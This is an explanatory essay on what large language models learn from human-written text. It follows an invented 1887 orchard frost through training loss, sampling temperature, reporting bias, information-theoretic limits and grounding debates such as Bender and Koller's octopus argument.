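# What language models learn about the world from text produced by humans

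## From an event in the world to a model's answer

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers mostly by training the network to predict text that people wrote. The trained models can answer questions about history, medicine and geography, often correctly. Most of what they can tell a user about the world comes from people who perceived something, drew a conclusion from it and chose words for it. Researchers disagree about whether a model that answers well has learned how the world works, how the people who describe the world think and write, or some of each.

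### One frost, followed to the end

In an invented example, the temperature in a valley drops well below freezing on a clear night in late April 1887, and the blossom in an apple orchard dies. The farmer is asleep, and two mornings later he finds the blossom brown. He remembers ice on the trough and concludes that frost killed the crop. A neighbour whose blossom has also turned brown blames blight. The farmer writes to his brother that the frost took everything, and the county newspaper prints a paragraph on the ruined harvest. Ninety years later, a local historian who has read the newspaper but not the letter writes one sentence about the frost in a book. Eventually somebody copies that sentence onto a web page.

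The page still has to get into a training set. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how developers of open models build one. The developers start mainly with Common Crawl, a nonprofit's series of web snapshots, each containing billions of pages. They add more carefully chosen material, such as Wikipedia and books, then filter out duplicates, boilerplate and toxic text. The filters make mistakes, such as flagging harmless writing in minority dialects, and people in the United States and other developed countries wrote a disproportionate share of what remains. A frost in Ohio is therefore more likely to appear in the training data than a frost in Anatolia. Software then cuts the page into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network trains on them. Later, someone asks a chatbot what destroyed the valley's apples in 1887, and it answers "frost".

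Any link in this chain can lose information about the event. The farmer also added an inference when he used the word "frost", since all he saw was brown petals and some ice.

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, describes the chain mathematically. Each state of the world *w* fixes a set of probabilities for the next token after the text so far, *c*. Two states are "linguistically equivalent" if those probabilities agree for every possible *c*. If frost and blight would have led everyone in the valley to write the same words equally often, no amount of text would let any system tell them apart, although a person might by examining a dead blossom under a microscope.

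### Next-token prediction and its loss

The training method, next-token prediction, resembles a guessing game that the mathematician Claude Shannon described around 1950. One player guesses a hidden text piece by piece, and the other supplies the right piece after each wrong guess. The network does the guessing in training, but it assigns a probability to every possible token instead of naming one. The training program then adjusts the network so that the token that came next would have received a higher probability.

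The score in this game is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next word. For example, if each word in the text "Frost killed apples" is one token, a model might give "Frost" a probability of 0.10 as the opening word, "killed" 0.50 after "Frost", and "apples" 0.25 after "Frost killed". With natural logarithms, the three losses are 2.30, 0.69 and 1.39, and their average is 1.46. If training raises the probability of "apples" to 0.40, the loss on that word falls to 0.92, and the probabilities of the other possible words fall by a total of 0.15. Multiplying the original three probabilities gives 0.0125, the model's probability for the whole text. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves in general that a lower average loss is equivalent to a higher probability for the training text.

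Now suppose that writers disagree. The training text contains a hundred sentences that begin "In 1887 the valley lost its apples to". Sixty continue with "frost" and forty with "blight". If the model gives "frost" a probability *q* and "blight" the rest, its average loss is

−0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln (1 − *q*).

At *q* = 0.5 this comes to 0.693, at 0.6 to 0.673, and at 0.9 to 0.984. As *q* approaches 1 it grows without limit, because the forty "blight" sentences add more and more to it. The minimum is at exactly *q* = 0.6, so a model does best by reproducing the split among the writers. The 0.673 at that point is the entropy of the text, a measure of its unpredictability. No model can get below it with only the opening words to go on. The extra 0.311 at *q* = 0.9 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

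The calculation did not depend on what killed the apples. If it had been blight, making sixty writers wrong and forty right, every number would be the same. Engineers speak of the "ground-truth token", which can mislead newcomers because the term means whichever token the dataset contains, both in *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) and in the field generally.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that a model trained this way may repeat the errors in its corpus. They also prove that it would make errors even if the corpus had none. Some facts, such as birthdays in their example, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, one should expect a model that has just finished this training to invent answers for at least a fifth of birthday facts. Much the same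 applies to a frost mentioned in only one sentence on one web page.

A loss without a term for truth can still reward a model for keeping track of the world, and Dalla Riva's main theorem states when. Suppose the hundred sentences come from many valleys, half struck by frost and half by blight. In the frost valleys 90% of writers say "frost", and in the blight valleys 30% wrongly say the same, so the overall split is still 60 to 40. A model that treats all the valleys alike cannot get its loss below 0.673. One that distinguishes the two kinds of valley, perhaps because other sentences mention ice, can reach 0.468. Merging the two kinds therefore adds at least 0.205 to the lowest loss the model can reach. In general, merging states adds nothing only when they produce the same text in the contexts that training covers. If something also pushes the model towards simplicity, Dalla Riva expects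 it to drop first the distinctions that reduce the loss only a little.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) describe another indirect reward for tracking truth, which arises because false statements cluster. In a set of news articles labeled for factuality, about 2.1% of event mentions were certainly false. If these were distributed at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time, but the observed figure was 0.09%, roughly double. A model that detects early that a page is unreliable can therefore predict the rest slightly better. However, the researchers trained small models on artificial data designed so that the "true" answer was the frequent one, so those experiments cannot separate truth from majority opinion.

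### Temperature

Training leaves the model with probabilities, and something must still pick a word. The plainest method is to draw at random, so that the model with the 60/40 split answers "frost" six times in ten. Most systems add a setting, the temperature, that sharpens or flattens the split first. The software raises each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results so that they add up to one. (Jurafsky and Martin divide the network's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, which comes to the same.)

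At temperature 1 the split stays at 60/40. At 0.5 the power is 2, so the probabilities are squared to 0.36 and 0.16, and rescaling gives a split of about 69/31. At 0.1 it is about 98/2. Near zero it is 100/0, and the model outputs "frost" every time, in effect taking a majority vote among the writers. Raising the temperature to 2 evens the split to about 55/45. Changing the temperature adds no information about what happened in the orchard, and turning it down removes the forty dissenting writers' answer from the output whether or not they were right.

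### Pretraining and post-training

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict a vast body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text and so may not answer a request. When users asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a similar instruction about gravity. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin divide post-training into three stages: instruction tuning, where the model learns to predict good responses to instructions; preference alignment, where it learns to favour responses that a judge preferred; and reinforcement learning with checked answers, where a program rewards it for solving problems correctly.

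Pretraining uses far more text than the later stages of training. For the open model Olmo 3, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining, 150 billion for an intermediate "mid-training" phase and 45 billion for post-training, which is under 1% of the total. But the volume of text used in a stage is a poor guide to its influence. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities the model gave its answers matched how often it was right, but afterwards they matched less well. The 60/40 split therefore describes a base model, and a finished chatbot may depart from it.

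Pretraining still relies mostly on human text, but the share written by models is growing. The 100-billion-token mid-training mix in *Olmo 3* (2025), for example, includes synthetic reasoning text. Synthetic text often keeps the content of the human text it was made from. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compares 10 billion tokens of real web pages with 10 billion tokens of question-and-answer text that a program made by rephrasing the same collection of pages. Average scores on six benchmarks rose from 0.373 to 0.440 with the real pages and to 0.441 with the rephrased ones. *It's All Training* (2026) pretrains a small model, with 600 million parameters, on synthetic text alone. It beat otherwise identical models pretrained on Wikipedia or on educational PDFs by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests. Even this model depends indirectly on human text, because the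 models that write synthetic text learned from it.

In preference alignment, the model learns from judgments of finished answers. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) describes human judgments as a signal about communicative success that raw text does not contain. These judgments are still opinions, and sometimes they come from another model instead of a person. In one widely used dataset, the preferred answer to the question of whether ketchup is a smoothie includes the false claim that Americans call all processed food in bottles "smoothies".

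Reinforcement learning with checked answers departs furthest from imitation. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open model, a program compares mathematical answers with known solutions and runs the model's code against test cases, rewarding the code only if it passes every test. The reward here depends on being right rather than on sounding like a person. People still supplied many of the problems, though, and the model had already been trained on human text. The method is also limited to answers a program can check, which excludes questions such as what killed the apples in 1887.

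### Three candidates for what a model models

Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, report that philosophers of science broadly agree that models are approximate, that they leave things out, and that several different models can fit one target. Calling something a model of a target therefore claims less than it may seem. A model can also predict well while misrepresenting its target. The best Earth-centred astronomy, for example, gave planetary positions correct to several significant figures. Good answers alone therefore do not show what a language model is a model of, and the three candidates below do not strictly exclude one another.

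One candidate is the text itself. *Language Models Model Language* (Borchmann, 2025) adopts the linguist Witold Mańczak's definition of language as everything that people say and write, with frequency of use as its main organising principle. Pretraining fits a network to those frequencies. In Borchmann's account, the network also learns relations among words, so it can produce new sentences by analogy, but it maps a "self-contained universe of texts" and not the physical world. If this account is complete, the model should do best on subjects that people have written a lot about. Its answer about the orchard should follow the common phrase, true or false, and might change with the wording of the question, because "what killed the apples" and "why was there no cider that winter" appear near different text.

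A model may also learn about the writers of its training text. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that a network predicting the next word can infer and represent properties of the person who produced the text. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a related account, in which pretraining teaches a model a range of personas and post-training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. On this view, the answer should depend on who seems to be speaking. The model should continue with frost if the prompt reads like the farmer's letter, and with blight if it reads like the neighbour's. It should also make the mistakes that writer would make and leave out what he could not have known, such as a laboratory result from 1950.

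The remaining candidate is the world. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a blog essay, argues that "next-token predictor" describes the process that shaped the network, and that this process probably built something like a model of the world inside it, much as a brain builds one by predicting its sensations. Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, add that centuries of observation and experiment have tied human texts closely to the things they describe. On this view, the answer about the orchard should hold steady across wordings and apparent speakers. If the prompt adds that the temperature never fell below ten degrees Celsius that week, the model should drop both the frost and the ice on the trough from its answer. It should also correctly answer some questions that nobody has written about. *Why We Need World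 Models for AGI* (2026) expects any world model learned from text to be uneven, stronger on abstract and causal relations than on exact quantities or on how things look. Such a model would reliably predict that a hard frost kills apple blossom, but would be much less reliable on how many degrees it takes or what shade of brown the farmer saw.

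## How text carries what its writers saw and inferred

A language model starts from sentences, and one sentence can reflect its writer's conclusions, theories and choice of subject. In his 1887 letter, the farmer told his brother his conclusion, that frost had destroyed the crop. He left out the observations behind it, the brown petals and the ice on the trough. He also relied on a theory, that hard cold kills blossom, which influenced both what he looked at and what he concluded. A man already sure of frost has little reason to turn the leaves over and look for fungus. The farmer also chose to write about that night rather than the forty mild ones before it.

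A reader can separate what a writer saw from what she inferred only where the wording allows it. "The petals were brown and there had been ice on the trough" gives the evidence, so a reader with a better theory could draw a different conclusion. "We had a frost, but the blossom lived" shows the writer's theory, because "but" makes sense only if she expected frost to kill blossom. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme recommended mining text for such sentences. If someone writes that she dropped a glass but it didn't break, a program can learn that dropped glasses often break. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, which hardly anyone would state directly.

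The choice of what to write about is harder to recover, since the nights that nobody mentioned left no sentences behind.

### The frost as a calculation

Suppose that frost strikes the orchard on one spring night in five, so that its prior probability is 0.2. An observer who inspects the trees concludes "frost" with probability 0.9 if there was one and 0.1 if there was not. He writes down half of his "frost" conclusions, picked at random, and never bothers to write that there was no frost. A written report therefore has a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 after a frost and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 after a frost-free night. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

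P(frost | report) = (0.2 × 0.45) / (0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.09 / 0.13 ≈ 0.69.

The same formula covers the other cases.

| What the reader has | Probability of this after a frost | Probability of this without one | Revised probability of frost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written report of frost | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Silence | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| The observer's denial, in person | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.03 |

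A written report of frost is as strong evidence as hearing the observer conclude "frost" in person, because his decision to write depends only on that conclusion. Information is lost only when he writes nothing. He is silent both on nights when he saw no frost and on nights when he saw frost but didn't mention it, so silence is much weaker evidence than a denial. The less often he records the frost he sees, the weaker that evidence is. If he wrote down only one "frost" conclusion in a hundred, silence would leave the probability of frost at 0.199, almost where it started.

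Information theory measures this in bits. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The answer to whether there was a frost carries only 0.72 bits, because "no" is more likely from the start. On average, the observer's verdict supplies about 0.36 of those bits, and the text, whether a report or a silence, supplies about 0.13. Because of his writing habits, the reader doesn't get nearly two-thirds of the information in his verdict.

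### What the data-processing inequality limits

The fall from 0.36 to 0.13 is an instance of a general theorem, the data-processing inequality. If each link in a chain depends only on the link before it, no link can carry more information about the start of the chain than the previous one did. For the frost *F*, the verdict *V*, the text *T* and a reader's answer *A*,

I(*F*; *A*) ≤ I(*F*; *T*) ≤ I(*F*; *V*),

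where I stands for mutual information, the average number of bits that one thing supplies about another. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies the theorem to a model's answers and separates three losses. Some of the relevant context never reaches the model's input, some detail disappears when the network turns the input into internal activity, and more can disappear when it turns that activity into words. Dividing the information in the input by the total uncertainty about the right answer then gives a ceiling that no model can exceed, whatever its size. With one observer's text as the input, the ceiling for the frost is 0.13 / 0.72, or about 18%.

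A model may be able to know more than its writers did. In the chain above, information reaches the text only through the writer's verdict, but real writers put down more than their verdicts. Suppose the neighbour writes that blight took his blossom and mentions that he had to break the ice on his trough. His report of the ice doesn't depend on his conclusion, so a reader may reasonably infer frost even though he blames blight. The inequality limits the reader to the evidence that got into the text, which the writer may have misread.

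A reader of many texts can learn more than any one writer knew. Suppose five observers like the first make independent mistakes, and each writes up half of his "frost" conclusions. Their five texts together supply about 0.43 bits, more than the 0.36 in any single observer's verdict. If two of the five report a frost, its probability is 0.80, and if three do, it is 0.98. If only one does, the probability stays at its initial 0.20, because the silence of the other four almost exactly cancels the report. The gain from combining texts depends heavily on independence. Five newspapers that copied one letter would supply no more than the letter, and five growers who all mistake a certain kind of blight for frost damage would supply much less than 0.43 bits.

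Limited computation also restricts what a reader can learn from text, whereas mutual information counts everything that a reader with unlimited time could work out. As *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) explains, extra computation can bring out consequences already implicit in fixed data without exceeding the ceiling. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, think the usual theory misses something important because it assumes unlimited computation. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play at board games without learning from human games. The rules and the training procedure are both short, so by the classical measures the finished program contains hardly any information beyond them, which is a poor description of what it learned. The researchers propose a separate measure, "epiplexity",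 for the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. With enough computation, a few thousand letters and harvest records from 1887 might reveal the path of a cold front that nobody at the time had mapped, but no amount of computation would recover a frost that left no trace in them.

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026), a paper on training models on model-generated text, points out that the theorem also stops applying once something outside the chain supplies information about the source. A thermometer log would supply such information about the frost, and a program that checks answers does so for mathematics. Randomness, including the kind that comes from a high sampling temperature, does not add information about the source.

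### Reporting bias

So far the observer has never written about frost-free nights. Suppose he now writes about 1% of the nights when he sees no frost. He then reports frost on about 95% of the nights he writes about, although frost occurs on only 20% of all nights. A model that predicted his sentences perfectly would give "frost" a probability of 0.95, which matches his text but greatly overstates how often frost occurs.

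Reporting bias is the difference between how often things happen and how often people write about them. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) illustrates it with a coin. If a text makes clear that the narrator reports every toss, a model's probabilities for "heads" and "tails" should match the coin's. Otherwise, they may reflect only how often people mention each result.

Gordon and Van Durme, who named the problem, counted phrases in roughly a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million. Writers described people as late fifteen times as often as on time, and mentioned somebody's eyes almost 400 times as often as somebody's spleen. The United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006, yet writers mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often. Gordon and Van Durme explain the pattern partly by the philosopher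 Paul Grice's principle that speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more, so nobody mentions that a pencil is yellow unless its colour matters. They attribute the rest to people's tendency to write about what they value or fear.

News coverage of a disaster depends on how far away it happened as well as how dramatic it was. *How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands* (2026) finds that 46% of the landslides in German news happened in the Global North, compared with 14% and 24% in two external measures. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) cites Eisensee and Strömberg's older estimate that, in American media, a disaster in Africa needs 40 times as many deaths as one in Eastern Europe to get equal coverage.

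Phrase counts would badly mislead a program that ranked events by how often text mentions them. A language model also learns from context, including sentences that take breathing for granted, so the counts alone are not enough to determine how much they distort what it learns.

Some of the clearest evidence that people leave out details they could supply comes from research on models that match pictures with text. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, examined LAION, a huge collection of images and captions from the web. They estimate that only 0.1% of its captions describe a spatial relation such as "left of" and another 0.1% say what a picture does not show, while 3.2% contain the word "black". To test whether people could supply such details, they paid people to caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With the standard instructions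 from an older dataset, 2 captions in 100 contained a negation and 2 placed the scene before or after some event. When the instructions asked for both, the numbers rose to 52 and 44.

Larger models still did poorly on spatial relations. Models of several sizes, all trained on LAION, scored between 26.0% and 30.6% on a test where guessing gets 25%, and the largest got 28.4%. Still, the paper's title claims more than its results support, because several commercial models from 2024, whose training data was undisclosed, scored above 90% on the same test. None of the models scored above 65% on negation. More captions of the usual kind evidently don't help much, but a different mix of data can.

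*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with official statistics and large surveys of the US population on subjects such as health, income and crime. It scored the models on a scale where 0 means no better than uninformed guessing and 100 means indistinguishable from the real figures. When the researchers asked whether, say, a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana, and read off the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no", the best models averaged 22 on questions with a single characteristic like age and 17 on questions that combined several. Asking outright for the percentage raised the best averages to 41 and 33.

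The improvement may arise because the first method picks up how people talk while the second can draw on texts that state rates, but the study didn't test that explanation. Even the higher scores are poor. On a subset of the harder questions, a rule that gave everyone the true national average, ignoring age, sex and other characteristics, scored 46, and the researchers conclude that the models had learned little about how rates differ between groups. Reporting bias may not be the only cause of the low scores, since such statistics are hard to learn from any source. The strongest models in the study, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, are well behind current ones.

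More recent models have a different kind of trouble with facts too obvious to state. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, asked models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Several recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. The researchers built 1,145 questions with similar traps and tested twelve models on them. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided 54.8% of the traps, and eight of the twelve avoided fewer than 30%. The researchers kept the questions that a strong model had already got wrong, so these figures don't show how often models fail in everyday use. When asked about the underlying fact without the practical task, the models often answered correctly. Wu and colleagues attribute the failures to distracting numbers in the questions rather than gaps in the training text. If they are right, models do learn much of what writers leave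 unsaid but have difficulty using it. It seems harder to learn from text how often things happen than whether they happen at all.

### A corpus as a society's inference

In *Generative Emergent Communication*, Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues (2025) give a more hopeful account of what a large body of text contains. They start from predictive coding, the theory that a brain constantly predicts what its senses will deliver and revises its internal model when the prediction fails. They propose that a society does something similar with language, which they call collective predictive coding. Its members settle on words and ways of speaking that help all of them predict what they will perceive. On this view, a corpus is a "fossil record" of a society's reasoning about its surroundings, and a language model trained on it learns an approximation of a "collective world model". In a short commentary,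 *Beyond Individuals*, Taniguchi (2025) adds that this makes predicting the next word the most effective way to learn a language.

Equation 18 of the longer paper expresses the central idea. Slightly simplified, it reads

*m* ~ *q*(*m* | *x* and *a* for every person and every moment).

Here *m* is a sentence, *x* is what a person perceives at a moment and *a* is what that person does. The function *q* assigns each possible sentence a probability, approximating the best inference from all that experience. The sign ~ means "is a random draw from". A sentence about the orchard would be a random draw from what the people of the valley would conclude if they could pool everything they had seen and done.

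In the mathematical part of their argument, the researchers assume that a shared message influences each person's internal representation, which in turn predicts what that person perceives. They show that a quantity called the "collective free energy" then splits into a penalty on the shared message, each person's prediction errors, and a penalty for private representations that stray from what the message predicts. They also rely on an existing proof about a naming game. Two players look at the same object and the speaker names it. The listener compares how well that name and his current name fit his own perception. If the new name fits better, he adopts it, and if it fits only a third as well, he adopts it one time in three. Played repeatedly, the game is equivalent to the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way of drawing samples from a probability distribution. The players' names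 become samples from what the two would infer by pooling their perceptions, although neither has access to the other's. The researchers cite one experiment in which the game's acceptance rule predicted people's behaviour well.

Taniguchi and colleagues assume that what holds for the game also holds for a corpus. They acknowledge that nobody has established whether ordinary human communication works like the game, and they arrive at equation 18 by choosing to treat a sentence as such a sample. They also assert, without proof, that a model predicting these sentences must develop internal representations with the same structure as people's.

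People don't write sentences the way equation 18 assumes. The farmer wrote from his own petals and trough, without his neighbour's evidence, and he wrote because the loss would matter to his brother. The equation doesn't represent that choice. Random draws from the valley's best collective judgment would mention frost on about 20% of nights, whereas in the example above 95% of the sentences did. One could add a term for what people choose to report, but a learner would then have to estimate it from the same text. More text may not solve the problem because, as Dalla Riva explains, different states of the world can produce the same text. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* suggests that a learner would also need constraints or assumptions that favour some states over others. Taniguchi and colleagues acknowledge that direct evidence for their framework is limited and that it does not fully cover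 pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context.

The proposal is more convincing about vocabulary than about reports. Generations of growers kept separate words for frost and blight because the distinction helped them predict what would happen to their trees. A model can learn the distinction from text without any experience of growing trees.

### Learning from other people's word

People also learn most of what they know from others. Nobody alive saw the orchard in 1887, and most people know their date of birth only because somebody told them. If secondhand evidence could not give knowledge of the world, most of what people know would not count as knowledge either.

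*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026) draws on a distinction made by the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Hume distinguished custom, in which a person comes to expect one thing after another by repeatedly experiencing them together, from education, in which repetition of an idea produces belief without the experience. A model that learns about events only from written records resembles the second case. Wu calls its evidence "report-mediated" but does not consider it worthless, since reports can include measurements and experimental results. The distinction depends on whether the learner has any access to the events that is independent of the people reporting them, not on whether the evidence is written. Sensor readings, for example, could arrive as text and still be firsthand.

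Human learners nearly always have some evidence besides the reports themselves. A child who hears that frost kills blossom has already been cold and has probably seen a plant die. An adult can also check the claim by hanging a thermometer in the orchard, or by covering half the trees on the next cold night and comparing them with the rest. She can ask the farmer what he actually saw. Over the years she also learns how people report things, because she saw some of the events described in the newspaper. She can then estimate, for the frost calculation, how often observers are right and how many of their conclusions they write down. Wu notes that revising one's probabilities after each report, even correctly, does not show whether the reports are a fair sample of events.

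A learner with only text can partly check a report by comparing it with others. For example, it can compare a farmer's letter about a frost in 1887 with a newspaper story and a printed table of temperatures, and work out which sources tend to agree. Historians catch errors the same way, but they also draw on a lifetime of seeing what people do and don't bother to write down. The text-only learner has only the reports, so it would miss a mistake that every local writer shared and that left no conflicting detail in the text. Searching the web only gives a chatbot more reports to compare. A thermometer in the farmer's orchard would give it firsthand evidence of the next frost, but not of the one in 1887.

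## What can be learned without perceiving anything

A person who reads about the frost of 1887 has felt cold and seen ice. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system without any such experience cannot learn what the words mean, which is a worse problem than having unreliable sources. They make their case with a story about an octopus.

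### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and eventually it can predict B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. They think it could keep up small talk. But if A sent instructions for building a coconut catapult and asked what B thought, it could only reuse something B had said to similar messages, such as "Cool idea, great job!" If A wrote that a bear was chasing her and asked what she could make from some sticks, it would fail, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with bears and sticks.

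The argument behind the story has three premises:

- A system that learns only by predicting text encounters only linguistic form, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file.
- Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate.
- Form alone does not carry enough information to work out that relation.

If all three hold, such a system cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

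The premise about training fits the octopus and a text-only base model, but not most current chatbots, which have also learned from people's ratings, the results of running programs and often images. Bender and Koller limit their conclusion to learning from text alone, and accept that a model could learn some meaning from text combined with other kinds of data.

The premise about meaning is partly a matter of definition. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes a rival view, held by Piantadosi and Hill, that meaning arises from how a system's internal states relate to one another. On that view, a system that has learned that frost is cold, forms on clear nights and kills blossom already has part of the meaning of "frost". Bender and Koller would also require it to connect the word with actual frost. They imagine training a model on English text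 and a large collection of photographs, with nothing linking the two, and then asking it how many dogs in a certain picture are jumping.

The octopus could learn about the world only from two people's chat, whereas a language model may have been trained on survival guides and hundreds of accounts of bear attacks. When Bender and Koller gave A's plea for help to GPT-2, a small model, in 2019, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!", but current chatbots give practical advice. Bender and Koller also argued that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies, since people always have new things to say, but a system that generalises from its training text does not need to memorise them.

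Good answers do not strictly refute the argument, though. Bender and Koller discuss programs that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without any translated examples. They write that if these programs ever became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They would avoid the contradiction by accepting that accurate translation does not require understanding. Anyone who says the same of every task gives up the prediction that the octopus must eventually fail, and is left with a claim about what the word "meaning" should cover.

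### Tests inside the text

Bender and Koller also imagine a model that trains on all the Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but never sees a program run. Colleagues objected that GitHub also contains unit tests, which give the correct output of a piece of code for a certain input. A learner could work out what setting a variable does from many tests that set x to 3 and then check that x equals 3. Bender and Koller grant this, but only for a learner whose developer has equipped it to recognise and interpret tests. They add that such a learner has partial grounding, meaning some link between the symbols and what they are about. They do not rule out that a learner could discover by itself what tests are for.

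Ordinary prose can pair a situation with its outcome, much as a unit test does, though more loosely. A fruit grower might write that she covered half her trees before a cold night and that only the uncovered ones lost their blossom. The reader has to trust her account of both what she did and what happened.

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, studied what a learner with unlimited data could learn by checking whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. These checks always give the right answer. If every expression has the same value wherever it appears, as in simple arithmetic, the learner succeeds by going through all possible strings in a fixed order and representing each expression by the first string that equals it. "2+2" and "4" therefore get the same representation.

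Learning meaning from text alone can fail when the value of an expression depends on context. Merrill and colleagues imagine programs that check whether a number *n* is below a limit *M*, where *M* is either an unknown whole number or infinity. Suppose the learner tries a thousand values of *n*, the largest of them 5,000, and the check comes out true every time. *M* could be infinite or it could be 5,001, and no finite number of checks is guaranteed to settle which. A learner that could run the programs, but only a finite number of times before being tested, would have the same problem, because it would get the same answers. The proof also requires the learner to be right for every *n*, however large. If *n* has a maximum, the learner can find *M* quickly by repeatedly halving the range. The result reflects a limit on what anyone can conclude from finitely many examples more than a weakness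 of text.

### What ideal speakers would give away

Writers' habits are another source of information. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) uses them to recover entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. For example, "There was a hard frost" entails "It froze".

Their simplest imaginary speaker picks at random among all the sentences he believes. Suppose that ten sentences are true on any given night, and that half the nights with a hard frost are windy. After "There was a hard frost", he says "It froze" with probability 0.1 and repeats "There was a hard frost" with the same probability, because both are true on all such nights. He says "It was windy" with probability only 0.05. In general, *x* entails *y* exactly when this speaker is as likely to say *x* and then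 *y* as to say *x* twice.

Since nobody talks like that, the main theorem concerns a speaker who weighs how much a sentence tells the listener against the effort of saying it. He gains nothing by telling listeners what they already know. For him, *x* entails *y* exactly when

p(*xy*) / p(*x*$) = p(*yy*) / p(*y*$),

where $ marks the end of the text. The left side compares going on to *y* after *x* with stopping there, and the right side does the same for saying *y* twice. If the two sides are equal, *y* is as redundant after *x* as it is after itself.

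The theorem requires a model whose probabilities are exactly right. Merrill and colleagues estimate that testing entailments between four-word sentences by counting sentences in a corpus would require about 10 billion sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. Ten-word sentences would require ten million times as many. Even a learner that knew every entailment in English, including that a hard frost implies freezing, might be unable to recognise either in an orchard.

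Real writers do not behave like the ideal speaker. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied the test to models from GPT-2 to Llama 2. On four broad collections of sentence pairs, the test detected entailment better than chance, but in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicted. The models assigned entailed sentences a higher probability than other continuations. The researchers then looked for redundancy in six kinds of text, including Wikipedia, news and restaurant reviews. Between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed from the five before them, whereas the ideal speaker would produce such a sentence less than 0.005% of the time. People evidently repeat themselves, perhaps to explain something. The text did carry information about entailment, but a learner that assumed ideal speakers would mostly have drawn the opposite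 conclusion from it.

### A ceiling on guessing what someone meant

*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* concerns what a speaker intends on a particular occasion. In its model, a speaker in a context *C* has a meaning *M* in mind and produces an utterance *U*. A human listener shares the context and infers the meaning from both. A text-only system receives just the utterance, turns it into some internal representation and guesses the meaning from that. If there are *k* possible meanings, the probability *p* of a correct guess obeys

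*p* ≤ 1 − [H(*M* | *U*) − H₂(*p*)] / log (*k* − 1).

H(*M* | *U*) is the average uncertainty about the meaning that remains after reading the utterance, and H₂(*p*) is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability *p*. The remaining uncertainty has two parts:

H(*M* | *U*) = H(*M* | *U*, *C*) + I(*M*; *C* | *U*).

The first term on the right is the ambiguity that would remain even with the context, and the second is the information that the context would supply. Better training cannot raise the ceiling, because nothing in the formula depends on the system.

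For example, suppose every grower who loses a crop writes only "It took everything". Sixty percent of them mean frost, 20% blight and 20% hail. The remaining uncertainty about the cause is 1.37 bits, and the formula gives a ceiling of 60% on accuracy, which a reader can reach by always guessing frost.

The proof combines the data-processing inequality with Fano's inequality, which links uncertainty to the rate of errors. In the model of communication, a speaker sends a single message to a listener who shares the same context. A companion theorem covers continuous meanings, such as colours, by counting any guess that is close enough as correct.

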